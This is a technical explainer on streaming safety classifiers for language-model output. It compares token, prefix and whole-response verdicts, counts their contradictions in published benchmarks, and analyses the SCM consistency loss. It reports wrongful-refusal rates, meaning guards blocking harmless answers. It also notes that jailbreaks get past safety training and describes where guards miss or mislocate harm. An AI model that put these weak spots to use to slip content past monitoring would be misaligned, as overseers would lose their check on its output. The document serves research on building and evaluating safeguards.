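# Enforcing agreement between span-level and whole-response safety judgments

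## Judging a response by its parts and as a whole

A safety classifier, or guard, is a model that checks a language model's input or output against a content policy. The policy lists what counts as unsafe, such as instructions for violence, encouragement of self-harm and leaked medical records. The guard outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to break the policy, and a threshold determines whether that number counts as a violation. Companies run guards because a language model's own safety training sometimes fails. A carefully written prompt (a "jailbreak") can get around it, and an innocent question occasionally leads to a harmful answer.

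Language models generate a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A span is any unbroken stretch of the response, whether a token, a phrase or a sentence. A prefix is everything from the start of the response up to a given token. A guard can give a span-level verdict on one part of a response, a prefix verdict on everything so far, or a whole-response verdict on the finished text, usually read together with the prompt. A streaming guard scores the text as the language model generates it and can stop the response midway.

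Providers have practical reasons to want verdicts before a response is finished. Chat products show text as it appears, so a guard that needs the finished response forces a provider either to hold everything back and make the user wait, or to show the text and risk that the user reads something harmful before the check is done (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026, *Predict, Don't React*). Stopping early avoids both problems. When Anthropic's streaming classifiers interrupt a response, it ends with the stop reason "refusal", according to the developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*. Early verdicts can also be used to remove text, and OneTrust's *Streaming Classification* describes a product that can redact chunks as classification results arrive. A verdict on a part can also show a reviewer where the problem is. Microsoft's *content filter annotations* gives the character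 positions at which a flagged passage starts and ends. Its example concerns claims without support in the source material, but someone reviewing harmful text would want the same information.

Parts of a response lack context when judged alone. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions and that whole-response verdicts come too late, so they check sentence by sentence. *FreoStream* (2026) argues that streaming guards in general block sensitive but harmless material and miss some jailbreaks because they can't see the text still to come. The loss in performance can be small. The Qwen team built one guard that reads finished responses and another that scores tokens as they arrive, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) puts the streaming version only about two points behind on average.

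### What a token score can mean

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's flat while the neighbour is away, and the chatbot gives the six-sentence answer below. The example and scores are invented. To keep the table short, each row covers a sentence rather than a token. The threshold for a flag is 0.5.

| Sentence | Is this part harmful content? | Is the response so far unsafe? | Will the finished response be unsafe? |
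|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I can't help you get into someone else's home." | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 2. "Breaking in is a crime, and people get hurt." | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 3. "That said, locks of this type have a weakness." | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4. *Names a tool and explains how to use it on the lock.* | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 5. *Explains how to avoid leaving traces.* | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 6. "Please respect other people's property." | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

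The three columns answer different questions, and published guards use all three.

Call the first a content score. It rises on harmful material and falls again when the material ends. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs with labels of this sort. A language model marked each sentence as harmful or benign, and the researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful words, leaving function words such as prepositions alone. Even in the harmful responses, only about a third of the words ended up with a harmful label. The Ant Group team behind *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) inspected these labels by hand and found a lot of noise. Its deeper objection is that harm usually comes from how words combine, so an isolated token often has no stable label to find. ("Tool" is harmless.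 So is "lock".)

A prefix score avoids that problem by covering all the text up to the current token. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, define it as

p_t = P(unsafe | x, r_1, …, r_t),

where x is the prompt and r_1 to r_t are the response tokens so far. The key idea here is the onset, the first point at which the response becomes unsafe. Every prefix that ends before the onset gets the label "safe", and every later one gets "unsafe". In the example the onset is the start of sentence 4. The opening refusal changes nothing, since Lenin and colleagues label a response that refuses and then complies as unsafe, with the onset where the procedure begins. The polite sentence 6 changes nothing either. By then the instructions are on the page.

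The last column is a forecast. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained a guard at Anthropic to predict, from each prefix, whether the full output would be harmful. Kavumba and colleagues make the idea more explicit. Their target is an average over possible futures:

V(x, y_1…y_t) = E[ O(x, y_1…y_t followed by a continuation) ],

where O is a judge's score for the completed response and the expectation runs over plausible continuations. To estimate it they sampled sixteen continuations of a prefix, four from each of four language models, scored the completed responses and took the mean. Their own illustration is the fragment "To build a bomb, first you must". Nothing in it is a usable instruction yet, so a guard looking for the onset may still score it as safe. A forecaster should give it a high score, if the likely continuations are bad.

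Some apparent contradictions arise only because the scores measure different things. At sentence 3 the prefix score is 0.20 and the forecast is 0.80. Both are reasonable, because no help has appeared yet but "that said" after a refusal is a bad sign. At sentence 6 the content score is 0.02 and the prefix score is 0.96, and again neither is a mistake. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two responses share a harmless opening and one later turns harmful. Ordinary training on the final labels pushes the score towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening. That score is exactly right as a forecast but wrong as a verdict on the opening, which is harmless.

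Real systems blend these meanings. Li and colleagues train on content labels, then treat each token's score as the probability that the entire response is harmful, including the part the language model has yet to write. To label data for its streaming guard, the Qwen team finds the first token at which at least 85% of sampled continuations turn out unsafe or "controversial" (the team's label for borderline content) and a second model, told to ignore what might come next, judges the text so far unsafe. The team labels that token and every later one unsafe, which makes these prefix labels. Yet *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports that the resulting guard overfits to the meanings of individual tokens, which would pull its scores back towards content scores.

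Software can add to the confusion. *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, a documentation page for Mozilla's any-guardrail library, describes how the library wraps the same guard and merges neighbouring flagged tokens into highlighted spans. In the example, if the guard had learned its labels perfectly, the highlight would run from sentence 4 to the end and include "Please respect other people's property." A reader would naturally take the highlight to mean that this sentence is harmful, when it means only that the response was already unsafe by then.

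### Two kinds of contradiction

Real contradictions remain even when the meanings of the verdicts are clear. A contradiction occurs when the span-level verdicts, combined by a stated rule, imply a different answer from the whole-response verdict. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether there is a contradiction. Suppose a separate guard scores the finished response at 0.96, which is unsafe, and the parts have the content scores in the table. The maximum of those scores is 0.90, which is also unsafe, so the verdicts agree. If the rule is the mean instead, the combined score is 1.88 / 6 ≈ 0.31, which is safe and contradicts the whole-response verdict.

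Suppose we keep the maximum and the same response but use a weaker whole-response guard. Four of the six sentences give no instructions, and three of those are refusals, warnings or preaching. If the weaker guard gives them too much weight, it might score the whole response at 0.35, which leaves a flagged part in a response judged safe. Here the part's score is correct, but it could just as easily be the wrong one. In an answer about choosing a better lock, a sentence naming the tool that defeats cheap locks might score 0.70 on its own, while the answer as a whole deserves 0.05.

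A different response might leave out the instructions and spread the help over three bland sentences about how this type of lock works, what locksmiths carry, and when blocks of flats tend to be empty. Their content scores might be 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35. The maximum is 0.35, so no part gets a flag. A guard that scores the whole response together with the question about the neighbour's flat might give 0.90. It would then judge the whole unsafe even though no part is flagged, and in this case it would probably be right. But a whole-response guard can also produce this pattern by mistake, for instance when an alarming prompt raises the score of a plain refusal.

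So we can't tell from a contradiction which verdict is wrong, and both may be correct if the rule linking the parts to the whole is mistaken.

### Counting errors

A false positive is a safe item that the guard flags, and a false negative is an unsafe item that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high.

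Suppose 20 out of 100 responses are unsafe, and a guard flags 25, of which 16 are unsafe. It makes 9 false positives and 4 false negatives. Precision is 16/25 = 0.64, recall is 16/20 = 0.80, and F1 is about 0.71. The false-positive rate is 9 out of the 80 safe responses, or about 11%.

Safety judgments can be scored per response or per token, and a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. Lenin and colleagues add two errors that only a streaming guard can make. It can flag a prefix of a response that would have stayed safe, or flag unsafe content after the user has already seen it. Ordinary response-level F1 still counts a late flag as a success.

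### Why one flagged token can decide everything

The simplest guard that stops generation compares each new score with the threshold and ends the response the first time a score reaches it. This amounts to the maximum rule, because the response counts as unsafe exactly when its highest score reaches the threshold, and no later token can lower the highest score. Sharma and colleagues note that the system cannot take back a decision to stop.

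This makes a false flag much harder to correct than a miss. If the guard misses an unsafe token, it gets another chance at the next one. If it wrongly flags token 40 of a safe 500-token answer, the model never generates the other 460 tokens, so nobody can run a whole-response guard on the finished answer and find that it was safe. Early stopping in live use therefore removes some of the evidence that the two kinds of judgment disagree.

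Small error rates also add up. If a guard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm at each token, independently of the others, its chance of at least one false alarm over 500 tokens is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring scores are based on almost the same text, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, a long safe answer gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm than a short one.

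Designers mostly respond by requiring more than one flagged token. Qwen's streaming guard needs two in a row. Lenin and colleagues stop the response at a single score of 0.975 or two consecutive scores of 0.70. In training their guard, Cunningham and colleagues average scores over 16 tokens so that one high score can't get a whole sequence flagged. Li and colleagues wait until k tokens anywhere in the response are flagged. They found that as k went from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

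Requiring several high scores before flagging a response also delays detection. With thresholds set to allow 1% false alarms, *Run One, Get Two* (2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 tokens for a detector that fires on one crossing and 17 for Qwen's guard, though the guard's two-token requirement may explain only part of that gap. Lenin and colleagues point out that a rule requiring a long run of high scores can never catch a harmful answer three words long.

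### Four approaches

No stopping rule makes the verdicts agree by itself, and training often works against agreement because, as *ADTGuard* (2026) observes, many streaming detectors learn from labels on whole responses but then have to score tokens. Researchers have tried four approaches. Li and colleagues train the two verdicts to agree with a consistency regularizer, an extra term in the training loss that penalizes the model when its whole-response score is high but none of its token scores is. Other systems compute the whole verdict from the parts, so the two can't conflict; *SingProbe Technical Report*, for example, uses the highest token score as the response's score. Sharma and colleagues instead derive token labels from the whole-response label, training the score at every prefix towards the label of the finished text. The fourth approach keeps the verdicts independent and uses their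 disagreement, as in the two-tier version of *PGuard* (2026), where a token-level scorer checks all traffic and a separate reasoning guard decides what to do with whatever the scorer flags.

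## How often the two verdicts contradict each other

To count contradictions directly, researchers need both verdicts on the same responses and a stated rule for combining span-level judgments into a verdict on the whole response. Few published measurements include both. Most give only an average accuracy for each verdict, so readers must infer the number of contradictions from the gap between the averages.

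### The responses that FineHarm discarded

The closest thing to a direct count comes from the data cleaning for FineHarm, a word-labelled dataset that Li and colleagues built. They started with labels on whole responses. WildGuard, an existing collection of labelled prompts and responses, supplied 29,564 benign responses and 8,338 harmful ones. To get more harmful examples, the researchers had a language model without safety training answer further prompts, and three moderation tools (Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation API and LlamaGuard) voted on each answer. This brought the number of harmful responses to 14,064.

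The researchers then compared these labels with the sentence labels, which came from another language model. They kept a harmful response only if at least one of its sentences was labeled harmful, and a benign response only if none were. This is the maximum rule again, so every response they discarded had sentence labels that contradicted its whole-response label.

| Whole-response label | Before filtering | After filtering | Lost |
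|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 14,064 | 12,837 | 1,227 (8.7%) |
| Benign | 29,564 | 16,245 | 13,319 (45.1%) |

The paper doesn't separately report how many responses the filter removed, but neither its main text nor its appendix mentions any other reason for dropping responses. Contradictions therefore probably account for nearly all of the dropped responses, though a few may have been dropped for other reasons, such as badly formatted output from a labelling model.

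The 45% is not the share of safe responses that contain something harmful, because the labelling model is instructed to mark sentences that are "harmful or sensitive", and plenty of safe answers contain sensitive sentences. The model is also instructed to check the user's input first, but the template includes only the response. With this setup, it would probably mark the sentence about defeating cheap locks in an answer about choosing a better lock.

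Small errors also add up across sentences, as they do across tokens. The benign responses that survived average about ten sentences. A labeller that wrongly marks 6% of harmless sentences, independently of one another, would reject 1 − 0.94^10 ≈ 46% of ten-sentence responses, which is enough to produce the whole loss. Harmful responses are much easier to keep, because they need only one marked sentence and those that survived average 21 sentences.

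In each of the 1,227 discarded harmful responses, the labeller went through the whole text and found no sentence to mark. Some of these responses may spread their harm across sentences that look harmless on their own, and others may have the wrong whole-response label. Li and colleagues don't say how many belong to each group.

Li and colleagues drew FineHarm's training, validation and test sets from the filtered responses, so researchers cannot use the dataset to train or test a guard on responses whose sentence labels contradict the overall label.

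### The same guard on unfinished and finished responses

FineHarm's two sets of labels came from different judges, which may have applied different standards of harm. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by running each guard on both finished responses and prefixes that grow one sentence at a time. For safe responses, they report how often each guard flags at least one prefix. They don't report how often the guard then judges the finished response safe, but their scores on one benchmark imply a minimum.

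The benchmark is XSTest, which consists largely of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The version with responses has 446 of them, of which 78 are unsafe and 368 safe. LlamaGuard3-8B, a guard from Meta, flagged 56 of the safe responses at some prefix. On finished responses its F1 was 90.4%. Suppose it caught all 78 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 17 safe ones. Its F1 would then be

2 × 78 / (2 × 78 + 17) ≈ 90.2%,

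which is already too low, and missing any unsafe response would lower it further. The guard therefore wrongly flagged at most 16 finished responses. At least 40 safe responses, or 11% of them, got a flag partway through and a clean verdict at the end.

The same arithmetic gives at least 22 such responses for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Yu and colleagues used as a guard without extra training, and at least 13 for WildGuard-7B, a guard trained on the WildGuard data. It gives no useful minimum for LlamaGuard4-12B or Gemini-3.5-Flash. This method is close to a direct count, but it covers only safe responses. In every contradiction it finds, the benchmark's label matches the whole-response verdict.

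Contradictions seem to be more common when the text includes a model's reasoning as well as its answer. On StreamSafe, a test set of such text built by Yu and colleagues, WildGuard-7B flagged 45% of the safe responses at some prefix, but its F1 on the finished responses was 95.4%. Unless unsafe responses outnumbered safe ones by more than four to one, it must have judged some of those flagged responses safe once they were finished. Lenin and colleagues suggest that reasoning is hard to judge midway because a model may deliberate over a harmful request for several hundred tokens before declining it.

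### Last token against any token

Another group, at Alibaba, compared two ways of reading a guard's scores. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, had ten open models answer prompts from four safety datasets. For three of the datasets a language model, Kimi-K2, labelled the finished responses. For the fourth, S-Eval, the labels came from an evaluation that the dataset's creators provided. The researchers then calculated two F1 scores for each guard. The first uses only the guard's verdict at the last token, when it has the whole response in view. The second counts a response as flagged if any token gets a flag along the way. These are some of the results for responses to prompts from the WildGuard dataset:

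| Guard | F1, last token | F1, any token |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldHead | 0.585 | 0.331 |
| DSA:RTB | 0.690 | 0.458 |
| RoBERTa | 0.796 | 0.766 |
| Kelp | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.481 | 0.560 |
| ShieldGemma2 | 0.434 | 0.635 |

ShieldHead, DSA:RTB and Kelp are small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they protect. The researchers trained RoBERTa, an older and fairly small language model, as a guard. They used LlamaGuard3 and ShieldGemma2, which are much larger guards, as released.

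For ShieldHead and DSA:RTB, the fall in F1 must come from flagging more safe responses. The last token is itself one of the tokens, so the any-token rule still catches every unsafe response that the last-token verdict caught. Each response that only the any-token rule flags is a contradiction, because the guard judges some token unsafe but its final verdict is safe.

F1 scores don't count these contradictions, but they do allow a rough minimum. The test set for Qwen3-8B, the default model in the text experiments, has 1,725 responses, of which 284 are unsafe. If a guard flags N responses and T of them are unsafe, then F1 = 2T / (N + 284), which rearranges to N = 2T / F1 − 284. ShieldHead's last-token score is 0.585. Since T can't be larger than N, T must be at least 118. Moving to the any-token rule leaves T the same or raises it, so N grows by at least

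2 × 118 × (1/0.331 − 1/0.585) ≈ 310.

At least 310 responses, or 18% of the test set, therefore had a flagged token and a safe final verdict. The true number could be several times higher. For DSA:RTB the same calculation gives at least 221 responses, or 13%.

ShieldGemma2 moves the other way because its whole-response verdicts were poor to begin with. A guard that misses many unsafe responses can gain more from extra chances to catch them than it loses to added false positives. Results after further training support this explanation. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained ShieldGemma2 on their own data, its last-token F1 rose to 0.847 and its any-token F1 to 0.798. Its final verdicts were now good enough that the extra chances to flag a response lowered F1.

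Judging a response from its last token can also give the wrong verdict. Li, Wu and colleagues argue that a polite or cautious closing remark can dominate the score at that token, and that harm sometimes appears in the middle of a response and ends before the response does. In that case, the token-level flag correctly marks harm that the final verdict misses.

However, a guard can get a higher any-token F1 without placing its flags sensibly. On MMSafetyBench, a test with images, LlamaGuard3's F1 rises from 0.236 to 0.708 under the any-token rule. But 110 of the 200 test responses are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every response would score 2 × 110 / (200 + 110) ≈ 0.710. DSA:RTB gets exactly that score under the any-token rule. It also flags every response under that rule on FigStep, a second image test, even though its F1 there is almost the same under both rules (0.7462 and 0.7461).

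These results need some caution because the researchers were promoting their own guard, Kelp, which they trained with a loss that discourages abrupt changes in token scores. Where a rival's training code wasn't public, they wrote their own version from the published description, and a weak reconstruction would exaggerate the problem. They also fed LlamaGuard3 and ShieldGemma2 the responses in chunks of ten tokens, and the paper doesn't make clear whether each chunk included the text before it. If it didn't, those two guards were judging fragments, and the argument that flags can only be added doesn't apply to them. RoBERTa's small drop, from 0.796 to 0.766, still shows that a guard can avoid a large gap without special training for streaming.

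### Separate guards for the two jobs

Qwen3Guard's whole-response and streaming versions are separate models that the same team trained under the same policy. In averages that Lenin and colleagues compiled across six English benchmarks, the largest whole-response model, with 8 billion parameters, has an F1 of 83.6, and the streaming model of the same size has 80.4. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives 83.9 and 81.1, because it adds a seventh benchmark and takes the better of two settings on each. The gap is under one point on BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers with human safety labels (86.6 against 85.9), but almost five points on XSTest (92.1 against 87.5).

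This three-point gap in F1 only suggests that the two verdicts contradict each other, and it is a weak guide to how often they do. Two guards that each get 10 out of 100 responses wrong could make the same 10 mistakes and never disagree, or have no mistakes in common and disagree on 20 responses.

*FreoStream* tested the smallest Qwen3Guard models (0.6 billion parameters) on GPT-4o's answers to harmless prompts that sound sensitive. GPT-5 judged whether the system had wrongly refused. Across four benchmarks, wrongful refusals averaged 28.4% with the streaming guard and 17.1% with the guard that reads the prompt and the finished response. If both guards saw the same answers and GPT-5 judged consistently, there must have been at least 11 in every 100 answers that the streaming guard blocked and the other guard let through.

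The streaming guard also let fewer real attacks through. Across four jailbreak methods, 17.2% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 30.3% against the whole-response guard. This small model therefore flags more harmful and harmless content alike, as one would expect from a guard that can flag a response at any token. A larger model seems to reduce wrongful refusals. The 8-billion-parameter streaming guard wrongly refused only 11.4% of the time, although *FreoStream* gives no figure for the whole-response guard of that size.

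### Flags in the wrong place

All the comparisons so far treat the verdicts as consistent if any part of an unsafe response is flagged. But a guard might flag the third word of a response whose harmful content starts at the hundredth. Under the maximum rule, the two verdicts still agree, even though the flagged text is harmless.

*NExT-Guard* looked for such cases in 300 responses, chosen because their unsafe parts were easy to locate. Human annotators marked the tokens with explicitly risky content, and the first marked token served as the onset. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard streaming model and SCM-7B, the guard that Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm, both tended to flag responses too early. Their first flags fell near the start of the response far more often than the human-marked onsets did. This compares two distributions of positions, so it doesn't show how many individual flags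 were premature.

The Qwen team's own test gave better results. Annotators picked the earliest sentence in which each response became unsafe or controversial, and in about 86% of cases the guard's first flag fell inside that sentence. The two findings may be compatible, because a sentence is much longer than a token and a guard can flag several words too early but still be counted as correct. The Qwen team also excluded responses on which its annotators disagreed, which probably removed many of the hard cases.

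Lenin and colleagues found that an intermediate version of their guard likely raised very early flags because it was reacting mainly to the user's prompt. Of its false positives, 37.4% came within the first three tokens of the response, when there was almost nothing to object to.

### Mistakes and disagreements in the labels

Some contradictions come from the people and models that supply the labels. The Qwen team chose sentences over tokens for its test because annotators often disagreed about individual tokens. If people can't agree on which word makes a response unsafe, a guard trained on one person's labels will contradict another's.

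Researchers studying hateful and toxic posts faced the problem of marking harmful passages before language-model guards existed. HateXplain, a 2021 dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, includes the words and phrases that annotators gave as their reasons for a label. In SemEval-2021 Task 5, a research competition from the same year, systems had to find the exact characters that made a post toxic. Such data could be used to count contradictions in purely human judgments, where people judged a post toxic without marking any part of it as toxic. Li and colleagues cite both datasets but give no such count. They built FineHarm instead because the posts in these datasets are mostly under 200 words, don't read like a language model's output and need costly human annotation.

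Whole-response labels can be wrong too. While improving their guard, Lenin and colleagues checked 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version against their written policy. They judged 66.6% to be real mistakes by the guard. In 19.4% of cases they found that the benchmark's label was wrong, and in 18.1% that the benchmark followed a different policy. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some errors had two causes.

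This check compared a guard with benchmark labels, so it doesn't count contradictions between two verdicts. It matters here because FineHarm's filter and every F1 score above depend on the whole-response label being correct. When a response is wrongly labeled "safe", a correct flag on a harmful sentence looks like a contradiction. The shares aren't error rates for the benchmarks as a whole, because wrong labels are more common among cases where a good guard's verdict differs from the label. The judges also had a stake in the outcome because they had written the policy and built the guard.

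Even if every label were applied perfectly, the two verdicts could contradict each other because safety policies differ. Under Lenin and colleagues' policy, a rude reply that helps nobody do harm is safe, while RTP-LX, a benchmark for toxic language, counts insults as harmful. If a provider took span-level verdicts from a guard trained on one policy and whole-response verdicts from a guard trained on the other, an insult in an otherwise helpful answer would produce a contradiction even if both guards worked as designed.

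## The case for training the two verdicts to agree

Suppose a response is unsafe exactly when some part of it is. Then a guard that flags a response but none of its parts has made at least one mistake. The main attraction of training the two verdicts to agree is that a training program can check for such contradictions on every response without human labels. Someone has to read a response to label it as harmful or not, and marking the harmful words takes far more work.

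The other argument is about streaming, where a guard must score each token before the rest of the response exists. During training, the full response and its label are available, so a loss that ties the token scores to that label trains the guard to detect early signs of trouble, such as the "That said" after the refusal in the lock example. In live use, the guard still has only the prefix, but it has learned from thousands of responses how such prefixes tend to end.

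Li and colleagues make both arguments for the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), the guard they trained on FineHarm.

### From a rule to a loss

SCM starts from a Qwen2.5 language model with 0.5, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next token with two small scorers. The rest of the model, the encoder, produces a vector for each token that reflects the prompt and the response so far. The token scorer takes every vector and gives each token a score. The holistic scorer takes only the last vector, which covers the whole response, and gives a single score, c_hol. Because the scorers share an encoder, anything the encoder learns from the whole-response label also changes the token scorer's input.

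The training loss has three parts:

L = α·L_tok + (1 − α)·L_hol + β·L_logic

The first two terms are ordinary cross-entropy losses, which penalize differences between the token and whole-response scores and their respective labels. The weights α and β balance the terms. L_logic is the consistency regularizer, based on the rule that if the whole response is harmful, at least one token is harmful.

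To apply the rule, SCM needs one number for all the tokens, and it takes the highest token score, c_tok. In logic, "if A, then B" fails only when A is true and B is false. Here that means a harmful response with no harmful token. If the two scores were probabilities of independent events, this would happen with probability c_hol × (1 − c_tok). The rule therefore holds with probability

P(F) = 1 − c_hol·(1 − c_tok) = 1 − c_hol + c_hol·c_tok,

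and the loss is L_logic = −log P(F). It is zero when the rule is certain to hold and grows without limit as P(F) approaches zero. The scores aren't really independent, since they come from the same encoder, so P(F) is better understood as a smooth stand-in for the rule than as a true probability.

A few values show how the loss behaves:

| Whole-response score | Highest token score | P(F) | Loss |
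|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The first two rows are both clear contradictions, but the term heavily penalizes only the first, where the response is flagged but no part of it is. The second, where a part is flagged but the response is judged safe, receives a smaller penalty than two scores that agree at 0.5, or even at 0.9.

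Li and colleagues also say that every token in a benign response should be benign, but their formula omits this direction of the rule. A mirror-image term, −log(1 − c_tok + c_tok·c_hol), would give the second row a loss of about 1.66. L_tok already enforces part of this direction, because every token in a benign FineHarm response is labeled "harmless". Still, most of the contradictions that can be inferred from published scores pair a flag partway through with a clean final verdict, and L_logic does very little to prevent those.

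### Which score gives way

A contradiction can end in two ways, and the gradient of the loss shows which one training favors. In the first row of the table, the derivatives are

∂L_logic/∂c_hol = (1 − c_tok) / P(F) = 0.8 / 0.28 ≈ 2.86

∂L_logic/∂c_tok = −c_hol / P(F) = −0.9 / 0.28 ≈ −3.21.

To reduce the loss, training raises the highest token score and lowers the whole-response score. If the response is harmful, this improves the token score but makes the whole-response score less accurate.

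How much damage this does depends on the other loss terms. Training adjusts the network's raw outputs, which a further function maps to scores between 0 and 1. Scores near either end respond less to these adjustments, so each derivative has to be multiplied by score × (1 − score). The upward push on the token score is then about 0.51 and the downward push on the whole-response score about 0.26. L_hol pushes the whole-response score back up by only 0.10, because that score is already close to its label. If L_hol and L_logic had equal weights, together they would lower a correct score. If the highest token score also stayed at 0.2, the pushes would balance at a whole-response score of 0.625.

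The token score would usually rise, and once it reaches 0.9, the downward push on the whole-response score shrinks to about 0.01. The rule causes trouble when no token should score high, as in the three bland sentences about locks, locksmiths' tools and empty flats. The whole-response verdict is right in that case, and the guard can satisfy the rule only by flagging a sentence that looks harmless or by lowering its confidence in the correct verdict.

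Because c_tok is a maximum, the gradient reaches only the highest-scoring token, even if that token is outside the harmful part. The derivative with respect to c_tok is never positive, so the term can raise a token score but never lower one. A token scorer that gave every token a 1 would satisfy the rule perfectly.

This means that the link in SCM can supplement token labels but can't replace them. When Li and colleagues set α to 0, which removes the token labels from training, performance was relatively low, and they attributed this to frequent false alarms. False alarms are expected from the formula, because without L_tok no part of the loss ever pushes a token score down.

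The formula predates language-model guards and is known in fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true, as the Reichenbach implication. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, studied what happens when neural networks train on rules of this kind. In their example, the rule is that all ravens are black, and a model reports a raven that isn't black. The bird may be black, it may not be a raven, the model may be wrong on both counts, or the raven may be an exception to the rule. They point out that the model's outputs can't reveal an exception. For a guard, an exception is a response that is harmful as a whole although no part of it is harmful.

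Van Krieken and colleagues also argue that "it wasn't a raven" is the likeliest correction, because there are far more non-black things that aren't ravens than there are ravens. The same reasoning suggests that in ordinary chatbot traffic, where most responses are safe, when a response is flagged but none of its spans are, the whole-response flag is often a false alarm. The Reichenbach formula makes both corrections at once. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) describes the general pattern, in which a high score for the "if" part raises the score for the "then" part, and a low score for the "then" part lowers the score for the "if" part.

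Other formulas for "if A, then B" would split the correction between the two scores differently. The Gödel implication equals 1 when c_tok is at least as high as c_hol, and c_tok otherwise. In the first row of the table, it would raise the token score and leave the whole-response score unchanged. A designer who trusts the whole-response verdict more could use that formula or block the gradient from reaching c_hol, which Li and colleagues don't mention doing. Neither change is sure to help. Van Krieken and colleagues found that several implications, including some of the best known, are highly unsuitable for training neural networks.

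Researchers have turned rules into losses for many other tasks. Li and colleagues cite two precedents for their own loss term, Rocktäschel, Singh and Riedel (2015) on extracting relations from text and Ruize Wang and colleagues (2020) on detecting propaganda. Tao Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, used such losses to stop a model from giving incompatible answers about which sentences imply which. In the same year, Rei and Søgaard's *Jointly Learning to Label Sentences and Tokens* trained one network on both levels so that each could inform the other. SCM combines rule-based losses with this joint training. More recently, *SingProbe Technical Report* described a related loss for classifying the user's prompt, which includes the product of the "safe" score and the highest risk-category score. That product is large only when the guard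 gives the same prompt high scores for both safety and risk.

### What the logic term added

Li and colleagues trained SCM with and without L_logic at all three sizes. Precision and recall below are for harmful responses, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses. The last two columns give counts calculated from the published rates, assuming the test set is a tenth of FineHarm, with 1,284 harmful responses and 1,624 benign ones.

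| Size | Logic term | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | without | 98.46 | 89.87 | 94.78 | 130 | 18 |
| 0.5B | with | 95.09 | 95.17 | 95.64 | 62 | 63 |
| 1.5B | without | 91.79 | 91.50 | 92.53 | 109 | 105 |
| 1.5B | with | 97.37 | 97.97 | 97.91 | 26 | 34 |
| 7B | without | 99.00 | 92.36 | 96.13 | 98 | 12 |
| 7B | with | 97.12 | 97.19 | 97.45 | 36 | 37 |

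Macro F1 rises every time, and recall rises by about five to six points. At 0.5B and 7B, however, false alarms roughly triple. This is consistent with L_logic only being able to raise token scores. At those two sizes, it mainly makes the guard more likely to flag, and the misses it prevents outnumber the false alarms it adds.

Lowering the threshold might have had much the same effect as adding L_logic. Without L_logic, the 0.5B and 7B models have very high precision and much lower recall, as one would expect if the stopping rule were too strict. Raising k, the number of flagged tokens SCM waits for, has the same effect. Li and colleagues give the settings for the full models (k = 4, with thresholds of 0.6 or 0.7) but not for the versions without L_logic, so readers can't tell how well those versions were tuned.

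The 1.5B result is harder to explain that way, because both kinds of error fall sharply, but it may be partly due to luck in training. Without the term, the 1.5B model unexpectedly does worse than the 0.5B model. Among the ordinary whole-response classifiers that Li and colleagues trained for comparison, the 7B model also does worse than a smaller one, with a macro F1 of 92.75 against 98.19 for the 1.5B model. If scores can vary by five points for no obvious reason, a gain of 5.4 points from one pair of runs is weak evidence, and gains of 0.9 and 1.3 points are weaker still. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs.

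Most of SCM's advantage at 0.5B and 7B comes from token labels and joint training rather than the logic term. Applied to growing prefixes, the whole-response classifiers scored 88.77, 87.79 and 78.60 in order of size. Even without the logic term, token labels and joint training put SCM 6.0, 4.7 and 17.5 points ahead of them.

The test also favors the rule, because FineHarm's filter makes the rule true of all the test data. The ablation measures how the term performs when the rule always holds, but not how it affects a response whose harm is spread across sentences that each look harmless.

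Li and colleagues do not report how often SCM's two verdicts contradict each other, with or without the L_logic term. They calculate accuracy only for whole responses, and they detach the holistic scorer after training, so the finished guard has only token scores. The ablation therefore tests whether L_logic makes a better streaming guard, and it remains unknown whether the term makes the two verdicts agree.

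The evidence that training on the whole-response label gives a guard foresight is mixed. SCM-7B catches over 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens, and on average it needs only the first 18%. But harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, and a third of those words are labeled "harmful" and spread fairly evenly. The first 18% of a typical response would contain around 25 of them. SCM needs to flag only four tokens to catch a response, so a guard with no foresight could catch it that early.

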